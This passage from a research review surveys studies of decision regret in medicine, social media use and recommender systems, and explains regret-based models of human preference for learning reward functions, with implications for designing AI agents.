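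Later work found several weaknesses in the scale. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* reports that Brehaut and colleagues did not check whether people give the same answers twice. Xu and colleagues did, with a small group who answered again a week later. Agreement was acceptable at 0.71, but the margin of error ran from 0.48 to 0.85. In the full sample, between 28% and 47% of patients gave the most favourable answer to each item, so the scale can't distinguish well among people with little regret. The reversed statements also seemed to confuse some patients. In *Decision-Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, alpha fell to 0.40, too low for the total score to mean much.

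Asking patients whether they regret a decision can also cause them to regret it. *Unexpected outcomes of measuring decision regret* (Marx and Politi, 2022) describes this happening to a patient in a study of breast cancer surgery.

### Typical scores and their predictors

Regret after medical decisions is usually low. Andersen and colleagues cite a systematic review of 59 studies of real decisions, in which the average regret score across studies was 16.5 and between 4% and 20% of patients scored above 25. The standard deviation within a study ranged from 2.2 to 34.5, so patients gave nearly the same answers in some studies and very different ones in others.

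The most commonly reported predictors of regret were poor physical health afterwards, anxiety, low satisfaction with the decision, and *decisional conflict*, or feeling unsure which option to take. Decisional conflict is the most relevant to an agent, because the agent can observe a user's hesitation before anything irreversible happens. But hard choices probably cause both hesitation and regret, so talking a user out of their doubts might not prevent regret. Andersen and colleagues add that low conflict may mean that someone hasn't engaged with a hard choice.

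*Timing of ileocolic resection for Crohn's disease*, a survey of patients after surgery to remove part of the bowel, found more regret among those who had complications and those who felt less involved in the decision. When the researchers analysed five such factors together, only involvement still predicted regret.

### Regret after sterilisation

The physician Katherine Rivlin says doctors should treat female sterilisation as permanent because the ways of becoming pregnant afterwards are expensive, risky and not always successful. The US Collaborative Review of Sterilization followed women who had the operation between 1978 and 1987. *Poststerilization regret* (1999) gives the results for 11,232 of them, aged 18 to 44 when they were sterilised. The figures below estimate the chance that a woman would express regret in a follow-up interview within 14 years of the operation.

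| Group at the time of the operation | Expressed regret within 14 years |
|---|---|
| Over 30 | 5.9% |
| 30 or younger | 20.3% |
| 30 or younger, youngest child under 1 year old | 22.3% |
| 30 or younger, youngest child 2–3 years old | 16.2% |
| 30 or younger, youngest child 4–7 years old | 11.3% |
| 30 or younger, youngest child 8 or older | 8.3% |
| 30 or younger, no previous births | 6.3% |

The younger women were more than three times as likely to express regret. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, the ratio fell to 1.9, so age accounts for only part of the gap. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (2006), a review of 19 articles, also found more regret among women who had the operation younger. Among the younger groups, women without children had the lowest rate of regret, so a prediction that they would regret it most would have been wrong.

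A surgeon could make these useful forecasts from two facts on a form, but they are much less useful as grounds for refusing the operation. Even among young women with a new baby, about 78 in 100 expressed no regret over 14 years, so a clinic that refused them all would turn away more than three women who would not have expressed regret for each one who would have. The figures also don't prove that a woman would lower her own risk by waiting until her child was older, because women who have the operation soon after a birth may differ in other ways from those who have it years later.

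Regret also took a long time to appear. An earlier report on 5,022 women from the same project, *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), found that 2.0% regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two. By 14 years, even the figure for the over-30s was more than twice the two-year figure. The comparison is a little unfair because the 14-year figure is cumulative, so it includes women who expressed regret once and later changed their minds. Still, a researcher who stopped after two years would probably have missed much of the regret. The 1985 report also found that almost all the characteristics it examined were more closely related to regret at one year than at two. A model that predicts early labels accurately may therefore do worse on later ones.

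Some regret follows changes in people's lives. GLOWM's *Sterilization*, a medical reference article, lists a new spouse and the death of a child among the events that often precede regret. A woman who remarries might well have refused the operation if she had known she would. Her regret comes from information that nobody had when she decided. Enough regret labels like hers could teach a model how often such events happen to women of her age, but not which women they will happen to.

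The rate also depends on what counts as regret. According to GLOWM, 26% of sterilised women in a 1982 national survey wanted more children, but only 10% wanted the operation reversed.

### Regret after prostate cancer treatment

Men whose prostate cancer has not spread can often choose between surgery, radiotherapy and *active surveillance*, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if it progresses. Men under surveillance can still choose surgery or radiotherapy later, as long as the cancer has not spread. Removing the prostate is irreversible and can cause lasting sexual and urinary problems.

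Three large studies asked men, years later, about their choice of prostate cancer treatment. *Association of Treatment Modality, Functional Outcomes, and Baseline Characteristics With Treatment-Related Regret* (Wallis, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used American cancer registries to follow men for five years after diagnosis. *Treatment Decision Regret Among Long-Term Survivors of Localized Prostate Cancer* (Hoffman, 2017) surveyed men 15 years after diagnosis. *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors* (Lunger, Meissner and colleagues, 2023) asked German men, an average of 16.5 years after surgery, whether they would make the same choice again.

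| Study | Men | Surgery | Radiotherapy | No immediate treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallis and colleagues, 5 years | 2,072 | 16% | 11% | 7% |
| Hoffman, 15 years | 934 | 15.0% | 16.6% | 8.2% |
| Lunger and colleagues, about 16.5 years | 3,408 | 10.9% | – | – |

The option that could still be changed had the least regret in both American studies. Gilbert and Ebert found the reverse with photographs and posters, which people liked less if they could still swap them. The worry that a regret target would favour irreversible actions therefore looks weaker for choices this serious. But the men were not assigned treatments at random, and those who chose surveillance may have had milder cancers or calmer temperaments. Wallis and colleagues adjusted for differences at the outset, and surgery still carried 2.4 times the odds of regret. *Longitudinal regret after treatment for low- and intermediate-risk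 prostate cancer*, by Hurwitz, Cullen and colleagues, found no significant difference between treatments. Its 652 patients had all attended a clinic that brings several specialties together, and answered the scale four times in three years, as Medical Xpress reported in *Decisional regret doesn't differ by treatment in prostate cancer* (2017).

Side effects seem to explain most of the difference that Wallis and colleagues found. Once they adjusted for the men's physical function after treatment, the type of treatment no longer independently predicted regret, but loss of sexual function did. One of the strongest predictors was how the men rated their side effects against what they had expected. Some men may have misremembered their expectations, but the finding suggests that accurate warnings about side effects could prevent some regret without changing the treatment.

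Needing further surgery can greatly increase regret. *Decisional Regret and Long-term Quality of Life After Artificial Urinary Sphincter Implantation* studied men who received an implant to treat incontinence after prostate removal. Those who needed another operation scored 18 points higher on the regret scale, and nothing else in the main analysis predicted regret. A comparison of treatments should include complications, because across thousands of patients they are part of a treatment's effects, though it would be outcome bias to fault one patient's decision because a complication followed.

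Regret about prostate treatment changed much less over time than regret about sterilisation. AUANews' *Making the Right Choice* reports that 13% of the cohort studied by Wallis and colleagues had regrets after both three and five years. Lunger and colleagues describe an earlier study in which their group questioned the same 1,003 men twice. About 9% had regrets seven years after surgery, and 12% had them thirteen years later. For this decision, labels collected after three years might be nearly as useful as labels collected after fifteen, at least for estimating the overall rate. A steady rate could still hide individual changes, with some men coming to regret the operation and others ceasing to regret it.

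These men had a strong reason to accept an operation they couldn't reverse, yet roughly one in nine still would not choose it again. This is some evidence that people don't fully adapt to serious, permanent losses, so a regret target would still capture part of the harm. The studies can't show how many of the others would have been better off with a different treatment but have stopped minding.

Lunger and colleagues also found slightly more regret among men whose cancer had not grown beyond the prostate, after adjusting for other factors. They suggest that these men later learned that a gentler approach might have been enough. If so, the men's regret grew as new options appeared after their choice. An agent's developer would face the same problem whenever a user compares an old purchase with a product that came out later. A fair regret label has to compare an action with the options available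 at the time.

Regret among the German men also varied with their role in the decision. It was lowest, at 9.7%, among those who said they had decided together with their doctor, compared with 11.7% among those who had decided for themselves and 15.2% among those who had left it to the doctor. The last group most resembles users who delegate a task entirely. But the men were recalling a conversation from sixteen years before, and a man unhappy with the result may be more inclined to remember that the doctor made the decision.

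### Predicting one person's regret

Two studies came closer to forecasting an individual's regret than studies that only compared groups. Both involved relatives who had made treatment decisions for patients in intensive care, and measured regret six months later.

Andersen and colleagues questioned 748 such relatives and friends in Pittsburgh, and 19% had moderate to strong regret. A statistical model based on facts available during the hospital stay, such as the patient's age and whether doctors limited life support, explained 3% of the variation in regret. A model that included how the patient fared explained 6%. Death or severe disability raised the average regret score by about 10 points, but knowing the outcome would still have helped little in predicting how much a particular relative would regret the decision.

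Gong and colleagues predicted regret much better among 336 relatives in Hangzhou, China. They trained four methods, three of them flexible machine-learning techniques, on 70% of the sample. The simplest method, logistic regression, performed best on the remaining 30%. Given one relative with high regret and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the one with high regret 87.5% of the time. It classified about three quarters of people correctly, identifying 70% of those with high regret and wrongly flagging 20% of the rest.

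This result looks better than it should for several reasons. Gong and colleagues used the lower cut-off, which classed 49% of the relatives as having high regret, including anyone who answered like Patient A. They also seem to have chosen the predictors using all 336 people before setting the test group aside, and nobody has tried the model at another hospital. The same accuracy would also be much less useful where regret is rare. If an agent's users regretted 1 action in 100, a model with the same error rates that checked 1,000 actions would flag 7 of the 10 that users would regret and about 200 that they wouldn't.

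A more basic problem is that all five predictors describe the relative: trust in doctors, anxiety, depression, income, and confidence in finding health information online. None describes the decision, so the model would give the same forecast whether the family continued life support or ended it. That suits its purpose of finding people who need support after the patient leaves intensive care, but such a model couldn't help an agent choose between sending an email and showing the user the draft.

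### Missing patients and unseen alternatives

Long follow-up studies lose participants, and those who drop out usually differ from those who stay. Lunger and colleagues contacted 5,797 men and analysed answers from 3,408. The men who didn't respond had a lower quality of life and had more often left the decision to their doctor. Among the men who answered, both were associated with more regret. If the non-responders who were still alive regretted surgery twice as often as the responders, the true rate of regret would be about 15% instead of 11%.

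The surveys also leave out patients who died. Hoffman reached 69% of the known survivors, but a man who left his cancer untreated and died of it within 15 years could not report regret. The 8.2% figure may therefore make conservative treatment look better than it was. In intensive care, relatives answer instead of the patient. Andersen and colleagues warn that less regret among relatives does not necessarily mean better decisions, particularly from the patient's point of view.

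Even a patient who answers every follow-up survey never learns how the treatment he turned down would have gone for him. Andersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people feel more regret when they know less about the option they rejected, because they are free to imagine it going well. Doctors can do little more than describe how other patients fared. An agent's developer can sometimes show users the rejected option itself. If the agent passed over a flexible fare, for example, that fare is still on record, and the user can look at it before answering a question about regret.

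## Regret in social media use and recommender systems

People open social media apps many times a day and often regret it within hours, whereas patients usually choose an operation once, and researchers may wait years to learn whether they regret it. In a week, researchers can collect more than a thousand regret labels, each for one phone session, and look for what would have predicted them. The apps depend on *recommender systems*, programs that decide which posts, videos or products to show each person. Developers have mostly trained these systems on what users do, such as clicking and watching, and much less on what users think of it later.

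### Labelling regret session by session

Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not Regret*, followed 29 Android users for a week, logging which features they used in Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk and sending them short surveys about regret. Participants judged whether they regretted using a feature by comparing what they got from it, such as news or contact with friends, with what they could have got by putting the phone down, such as finished work.

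Different features led to regret in different ways. Feeds from accounts people followed encouraged habitual checking and soon ran out of rewarding posts. Suggested posts beside the search box sidetracked people who came to look something up. Short recommended videos kept people watching a bit longer. A time limit on the whole app would therefore block the messages people value along with the videos they regret.

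Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, had seventeen adults in the United States install an app that, in a sample of their phone sessions, asked why they had opened each app and then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, the participants reviewed the screenshots and rated their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session" from 1 to 7. The researchers used this single statement instead of the five-item Decision Regret Scale because each person had to rate more than 200 sessions on average. They waited until the evening partly because people may need time to work out what they regret.

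OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted 34,313 screenshots from 664 social media sessions into activities such as messaging, searching and viewing recommended posts. Its labels matched those of human coders about 79% of the time.

Across all kinds of phone use, people most regretted opening an app with no specific goal, followed by sessions in which they meant to browse social media. They least regretted sessions in which they wanted to get something done. Within social media apps, they most regretted viewing recommended posts and comment threads, and least regretted messaging and searching. One participant said she was less likely to regret going on Facebook if she was giving herself "a nice break" than if she was putting off a task. A log of her actions would look the same in both cases, so a model would need information about her purpose to predict her regret.

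Guo and colleagues analysed several factors together and found that the time spent, the reason for opening the app, and the share of the session taken up by recommended posts or comments each predicted regret. Which app people used made no significant difference. These findings are associations. Someone who is tired or avoiding work may both scroll through recommended videos and feel bad about the evening, in which case removing the videos wouldn't remove all of the regret. Participants could also delete sessions before sharing them, and may have deleted some of those they regretted most.

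When people opened an app to communicate, more than 60% of the screenshots showed them doing something else. Their average regret was only slightly higher when they had drifted in this way (3.02) than when they had only sent and read messages (2.87), and both were well below the 3.95 reported when they had set out to browse. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who achieve a worthwhile purpose may be satisfied overall, even if they scroll for a while afterwards.

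### Predicting regret before a session starts

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) tried to predict regret before the person opened the app, whereas the previous two studies explained it afterwards. For a week, 21 people aged 18 to 33, most of them undergraduates at one university, wore an $80 smartwatch and let an app log their phone use. When they closed one of 12 social media apps, they received a notification to rate their regret from 1 to 7 and report whether they had stayed for more or less time than intended. The researchers analysed 1,445 sessions, half of which lasted under 90 seconds.

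Only about 20% of the variation in regret came from stable differences between people, and the rest came from differences between sessions by the same person. This is encouraging for predicting regret about particular actions. A model whose inputs all described the person, like the one from the Hangzhou intensive care unit, would have missed most of the variation.

The gap between intended and actual use was more strongly associated with regret than session length was. In separate analyses, the coefficient was 0.76 for the gap and 0.36 for duration. These appear to be the extra points of regret on the seven-point scale for an increase of one standard deviation. In a model that included both, the gap's coefficient was 0.72 and duration's fell to 0.18. Long sessions that people had planned were therefore associated with much less regret than long sessions they had not intended.

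But people reported the gap after the session, in the same survey as their regret, and people who are annoyed with themselves may be more likely to say they stayed too long. Guo and colleagues recorded intentions in advance and found that drifting from them had only a small effect, but they asked about a session's purpose, not its planned length. A stronger test would be to ask people as they open the app how long they plan to stay, then compare their answers with the log.

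Regret also depended on what the session displaced. It was about 0.3 points higher between midnight and ten in the morning, when people might have been sleeping, even after the researchers adjusted for longer sessions at night. Sessions that followed the use of a work app also seemed to cause more regret, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In interviews, people who had gone online to avoid a task said they had known at the time that they were avoiding it, so anticipating regret evidently didn't stop them.

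For the forecasts, Ahmed and colleagues counted a session as regretful if its rating was above that person's median, which was true of 34% of sessions. The model could use only information from before the session, such as the time of day, recent screen time, heart rate and movement. It had no information about what the person was about to look at.

The researchers measured accuracy by *AUC* (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen regretful case above a randomly chosen non-regretful one. The 87.5% for the Hangzhou model is the same kind of probability. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

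When the model had already trained on some of a person's sessions, its AUC was 0.732 with phone data alone and 0.740 with smartwatch data added. For people whose sessions were not in the training data, the AUCs were 0.536 and 0.555, barely better than guessing.

Suppose a person has 100 sessions and regrets 34 of them, and the phone sends enough alerts to catch half of those, or 17. If the model's scores follow a bell curve, the phone would also send about 12 false alerts with an AUC of 0.740, or about 28 with an AUC of 0.555. Sending alerts at random would produce 33 false ones. The better forecast might justify a brief reminder that the user can ignore, as Ahmed and colleagues recommend, but not locking the app. Some participants had already learned to get round screen-time limits, and one said that being told to stop could make him scroll more.

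Even the better figure probably overstates how well the method would work for a typical user. Only 5 of the 19 people with usable smartwatch data reached an AUC of 0.70. Ahmed and colleagues describe 0.732 and 0.740 as averages that count each person equally, but the individual results are too low for that to be true. Even if everyone without a published score had been just below 0.70, the averages could not have exceeded about 0.72 and 0.73. Heavy users probably counted for more, and one participant supplied 17% of all the sessions. Adding smartwatch data raised one person's AUC from 0.677 to 0.791 but lowered another's from 0.760 to 0.695.

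Another problem with the test is that sessions from the same day could appear in both the training and test data, because the researchers split each person's sessions at random, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. One of the most useful inputs was the previous day's screen time, which is identical for every session on a given day. The model may therefore have learned from the training sessions that a particular day was bad, then recognised that day in the test. A working system could learn only from earlier sessions.

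The labels are also relative to each person's usual answers, so when someone who nearly always answers 1 answers 2, that session is labeled "regretful". This may suit an app that looks for someone's worst moments, but an agent deciding whether to send an email needs to predict whether the user will mind, rather than whether they will mind slightly more than usual.

### How engagement misleads a recommender

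If people often regret what they watch, a recommender system that learns from their viewing will misjudge what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a system to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. They also note that people whom experimenters persuaded to stop using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier.

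Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. There is also a probability *q* after each video that the reflective self is still interested. Until it loses interest, each video is worth *v* to it, and afterwards videos are worth nothing. Every video also takes up time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. If the person visits the platform at all, then:

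average number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the overrun. The table gives the results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Platform's videos | p | q | Average number watched | Average net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
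| More interesting | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| More tempting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |

The platform can lengthen the average session from two videos to three by making its videos either more interesting or more tempting. Its data on session length would look the same, but the user's benefit would rise to 3 if the videos were more interesting and fall to 1 if they were more tempting. If the platform kept making them more tempting, sessions would lengthen until the user gained nothing from them. Beyond that point the user would be better off staying away, so engagement would drop suddenly from its highest level to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users quit.

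Temptation isn't always harmful in the model, because tempting videos may also be more enjoyable. If v rises from 2 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the user is best off when p is one half, where the average net value is 3. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.84, where the net value is zero again. A platform that wanted only to make its users happy would therefore still set p too high if it measured their happiness by session length.

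The model assumes that the reflective self is right. In the philosophers' examples, a person's conflicting values were years apart, but here the person holds both on the same evening. Many people would agree with the reflective self that a third hour of videos is too much. But someone who feels guilty about any leisure might regret an hour that did them good, and a system trained on that regret would steer them away from such hours.

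### Better recommendations still have to be chosen

Recommending whatever people will value most in hindsight can fail because they may keep putting it off. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) describe how one of them joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs, ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, and returned it unwatched four months later. That person finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

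In the model, each option has an *enrichment* value, which is what the user really gets from it, and a *temptation* value, which is its immediate appeal. Users choose based on a weighted average of the two. In the invented example below, the weights are one quarter for enrichment and three quarters for temptation.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 9 | 3 | 4.50 |
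| Popular science programme | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Cat video | 2 | 10 | 8.00 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |

If the system offers only the documentary, the user will scroll in another app and get an enrichment of 1. If it offers all three programmes, the user will choose the cat video and get 2. The best policy is to offer only the science programme, which gives an enrichment of 6. Anwar and colleagues prove that a system with full knowledge of the user should recommend whichever item gives the highest expected enrichment, taking into account what the user would otherwise do. If the user would otherwise revise for an exam, the system might do best to recommend something dull, or nothing.

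Anwar and colleagues tested this policy on 1,000 simulated users, and it beat systems that ranked items by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the alternatives outside the platform were tempting but poor, ranking by clicks served users better than ranking by ratings because it kept them from something worse. A more reflective target, such as ratings, is therefore not always better. However, the simulated users behaved exactly according to the researchers' model of how people behave. Another test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to generate the clicks and estimate how tempting each film was with their own model.

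An agent that acts for someone can book the sensible flight without first making it attractive to them. But if the agent offers a choice between a sensible option and a tempting one, a user in a hurry may pick the tempting one and regret it.

### Training on signs of second thoughts

Developers have tried several ways to find out what users think on reflection. Anwar and colleagues list short surveys about particular items, "show me less of this" buttons, and models that predict whether people will come back. Researchers usually combine these signals with clicks, which are far more plentiful.

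The most direct comparison of targets is a study of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues. As Anwar and colleagues summarise it, users were more satisfied with political tweets, and had fewer negative emotions, when the tweets were ranked by users' stated preferences rather than by engagement. The engagement ranking also contained more antisocial content. The difference in satisfaction may partly reflect the study's method, since both the ranking and the test relied on users' opinions of tweets. The difference in emotions is harder to explain this way. The study supports asking people what they want to see, but it doesn't show that asking about later regret would work better.

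In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of second thoughts in users' behaviour. They define *hesitation* as uncertainty that takes extra effort to resolve, and *tolerance* as continuing with something after realising that one doesn't want it. They considered calling tolerance "regretful engagement". In two surveys, mainly of Chinese software developers, 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation, and 59% said that spending a long time on an item and then finding it uninteresting left them frustrated or feeling that they had wasted their time. Also, 70% agreed that they would leave a platform where this kept happening, but the question was leading and asked them to predict their own behaviour.

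The researchers then ran live tests on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users. The platform had been training its recommender to treat every click as a success. In the tests, a click counted as a full success only if the user then watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. For two groups, all other clicks counted as failures. For two other groups, they counted as weak successes, with less weight the further the share watched fell below the user's average. Each group had 80,000 users and ran for a week alongside a control group of similar size.

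The proportion of users who came back the next day rose on average in all four groups, by 0.67% and 0.36% in the two where shallow viewing counted as a failure, and by 0.15% and 0.58% in the two where it counted as a weak success. The daily figures ranged from a fall of 1.82% to a rise of 2.70%, so no single group's result is convincing, but because all four averages were positive, there was probably a small real improvement. Time on the platform fell by 1.2% to 1.8% in three groups and hardly changed in the fourth.

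Most of these results would have been failures for a system trained to maximise viewing time. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session. But real visits are often less deliberate. Guo and colleagues' participants regretted opening apps without a reason more than any other kind of phone use, and that habit would also raise the return rate. Zou and colleagues didn't measure regret or satisfaction in the live tests, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from people who were glad to be back.

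Their signal also misses regret about a whole session, which is one of the most common kinds. It detects when a person starts a video, loses interest and leaves. But if someone watches every video to the end for two hours and then wishes they had gone to sleep, the system records each video as a success. No label on a single video would reveal that regret. An agent could have the same problem if a user approved each of 30 small purchases and later regretted the total.

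### The user's loss and the platform's loss

When engineers who build recommenders try to minimise regret, they usually mean the cumulative regret of online learning, which measures how much the platform loses while it learns what to recommend. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, instead ask what the user loses by following a recommendation. They study suggestions about where to go, because a trip takes time and fuel that the traveller can't get back.

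Suppose a restaurant across town gives someone 10 units of enjoyment but takes 6 units of effort to reach, while a nearby café gives 7 and takes 1. The net benefit is 4 for the restaurant and 6 for the café, so anyone who follows a recommendation to the restaurant ends up 2 units worse off than at the café. If the platform learns only from ratings of the food, the restaurant is its best option, and its measured regret would be zero even if it sent every user there.

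Uğurel and Yabe propose two rules for deciding when to make a recommendation. One allows it only if the trip is sufficiently likely to be worth the travel, and the other only if the user's expected calculated regret is below a set limit. If no recommendation passes, the system makes no suggestion and users choose for themselves. The researchers tested both rules on 250 simulated travellers in an invented city. The recommenders learned for the first 59 days, and the results come from day 60.

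| Policy | Average net benefit | Trips not worth taking | Travellers worse off than choosing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Trip likely to be worthwhile | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Expected regret below limit | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The ordinary recommender left 43.8% of travellers better off and 39.7% worse off. The regret rule closed about half the gap between the ordinary recommender and one with perfect knowledge of travellers' preferences. The rule worked best with a loose limit that removed only the suggestions with the highest expected regret. Stricter limits blocked too many useful suggestions and left travellers with their own, often worse, choices.

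The simulation supports counting travel costs and sometimes making no suggestion, but it gives little support for using regret in particular. The other rule, which doesn't use regret, did nearly as well, and the difference was smaller than the usual variation between runs. This fits the result from decision theory that expected regret and expected payoff rank options the same way. The travellers were also synthetic, and the researchers calculated the travellers' benefits with the same kind of formula that the rules try to estimate.

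Uğurel and Yabe describe the alternative in their regret rule as what users would have found on their own, but their formula uses the best activity in the whole city. An agent's developer would have to choose between these benchmarks. For example, an agent might book a hotel that is better than the one the user would have picked but worse than another on the same website. The user would have gained by delegating the task, even though the agent could have done better.

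### From videos to consequential actions

Recommenders can learn by trial and error because each error does little harm and another chance soon follows. Ahmed and colleagues' participants each supplied about ten labels a day, and the researchers required at least 13 sessions from a person before testing individual forecasts. If an agent made one large purchase a month for a user, it would take more than a year to collect 13 labels. Developers would have to rely on labels from other users, but the study's forecasts were weakest for people the model had not seen before.

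An agent would have much better information, though. Ahmed and colleagues point out that their strongest predictor, the gap between intended and actual use, is unknown before the session starts. An agent knows at least part of the user's intention from the instruction, and it can examine the draft, the price or the list of files before it acts. Forecasts about an agent's actions could therefore be more accurate than those from screen time and heart rate, which had low accuracy.

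Regret about an agent's actions may also be rarer. People usually give an agent a task because they want to get something done, which was the purpose that participants in Guo and colleagues' study regretted least. If so, most alerts from a model with error rates like the Hangzhou model's would be false alarms. A developer might accept false alarms before an agent deletes files, but not before it adds a calendar event.

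Live experiments would be harder to justify for agents than for recommender systems. A platform can show 80,000 people slightly different videos for a week, but a developer can't delete half its users' files to measure their regret. The developer could randomly vary whether the agent asks before taking steps that are easy to undo, but someone would still have to check whether the results applied to steps that are hard to undo.

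Approval clicks could mislead an agent's developer as views mislead a video platform. If an agent asks for permission at every step, a tired user may approve without reading, much as a viewer impulsively watches the next video. A model trained on approvals would treat these clicks as successes. Developers could identify careless approvals by collecting labels after users have seen the results.

The travel study's setting is the most similar to an agent's, because a wasted journey can't be undone and the system can choose to make no suggestion. But its travellers could always fall back on their own choice with no added penalty. In the ticket example, the user was in meetings while the fare rose, so an agent that held back to avoid causing regret could have caused it by waiting.

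## Regret-based models of human preference in machine learning

The researchers who studied phone use asked people how much they regretted a session. Some machine learning researchers use "regret" for a formula that predicts which of two examples of behaviour a person will prefer. The person doesn't have to feel regret and may only be comparing two clips of an animated van. Papers on "regret-based" training often use the word in this sense, so readers can easily mistake their results for evidence about users' later feelings. The formula is still relevant to agents because it scores a decision separately from how it happened to turn out.

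### Summed reward and advantage

Researchers who train robots or game-playing programs often show people pairs of short clips, called *trajectory segments*, and ask which they prefer. From the answers, a program learns a *reward function*, a rule that gives each step a number. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people's preferences depend on the rewards. The usual assumption is that people tend to prefer the clip whose rewards add up to more:

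probability of preferring clip 1 = logistic(summed reward of clip 1 − summed reward of clip 2)

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). The probability is 50% if the sums are equal, 73% if clip 1 is ahead by 1, and 95% if clip 1 is ahead by 3.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that summing the reward within a clip ignores where the clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, one clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first car hasn't lost any reward yet, so its clip has the higher sum, but they suspect most readers would prefer the second clip.

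They propose that people prefer the clip that departs less from optimal behaviour. Their measure uses two quantities. *V\*(s)* is the total reward someone in situation *s* can expect if they act optimally from then on. *Q\*(s, a)* is the total they can expect if they take action *a* first and then act optimally. The *advantage* of the action is the difference between them:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

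Despite its name, this advantage is never positive. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, and the prediction becomes:

probability of preferring clip 1 = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

In the ticket example, the non-refundable ticket has the best expected payoff, 500. The flexible ticket's expected payoff is 464, so its advantage is −36 and its regret is 36.

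### Winning tickets and cancelled trips

Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million. Buying one loses $1 on average. If the ticket wins, the buyer's summed reward is $999,998, which makes buying look far better than not buying. But the regret of buying is $1 whether the ticket wins or loses, and the regret of not buying is $0.

The same calculation for the flight gives the figures below. Hindsight regret, used in the earlier ticket tables, compares each ticket with the best option once the user knows whether the trip will happen.

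| What happened | Payoff | Hindsight regret | Advantage-based regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket, trip goes ahead | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-refundable ticket, trip cancelled | −300 | 300 | 0 |
| Flexible ticket, trip goes ahead | 580 | 120 | 36 |
| Flexible ticket, trip cancelled | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Only the last column is unaffected by luck. For both tickets, hindsight regret is on average 60 higher than advantage-based regret. The difference is the value of perfect information, which the agent couldn't have obtained by choosing a different ticket.

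Hindsight regret can still help developers identify information a system lacked. *A General Calibrated Regret Metric for Detecting and Mitigating Human-Robot Interaction Failures* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) used a rescaled version to find simulated driving scenes in which a robot car drove worse because of wrong predictions about other vehicles. Retraining the car's prediction model on the 23% of data with the highest regret worked about as well as retraining it on all the data. But a high regret score in one scene doesn't show that the car made a poor decision given the information it had.

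The definition of advantage-based regret seems to avoid outcome bias, but the people who give the ratings may still show it, for example by faulting the decision to buy a non-refundable ticket because the trip fell through. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people prefer good decisions to lucky ones. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and how researchers ask the question.

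### Preferences in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues compared the two formulas using a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Each move costs a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50. People recruited online learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

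The formulas were scored by *cross-entropy loss*, which is lower when a formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Guessing scored 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for people's actual choices. Regret predicted choices better than summed reward, but neither formula predicted individual choices well.

The researchers also used each formula to learn a reward function from the preferences, and then worked out how the van should drive to maximise it. Both formulas led to nearly optimal driving when there was plenty of data, but regret did so more often when there was little. The researchers had collected some of the preferences solely to help the summed-reward formula. Without those preferences, that formula led to driving worse than random moves.

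The experiment is good evidence that people consider where the van is heading as well as what it has earned so far. It can't show whether they disregard luck, because each move in the game always had the same result.

### What a program can learn from preferences

The case for regret also depends on what people's answers would reveal if they followed the formula. Suppose a safe action yields 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. On average, the risky action is better by 0.5 if the prize is 11 and worse by 0.5 if it is 9.

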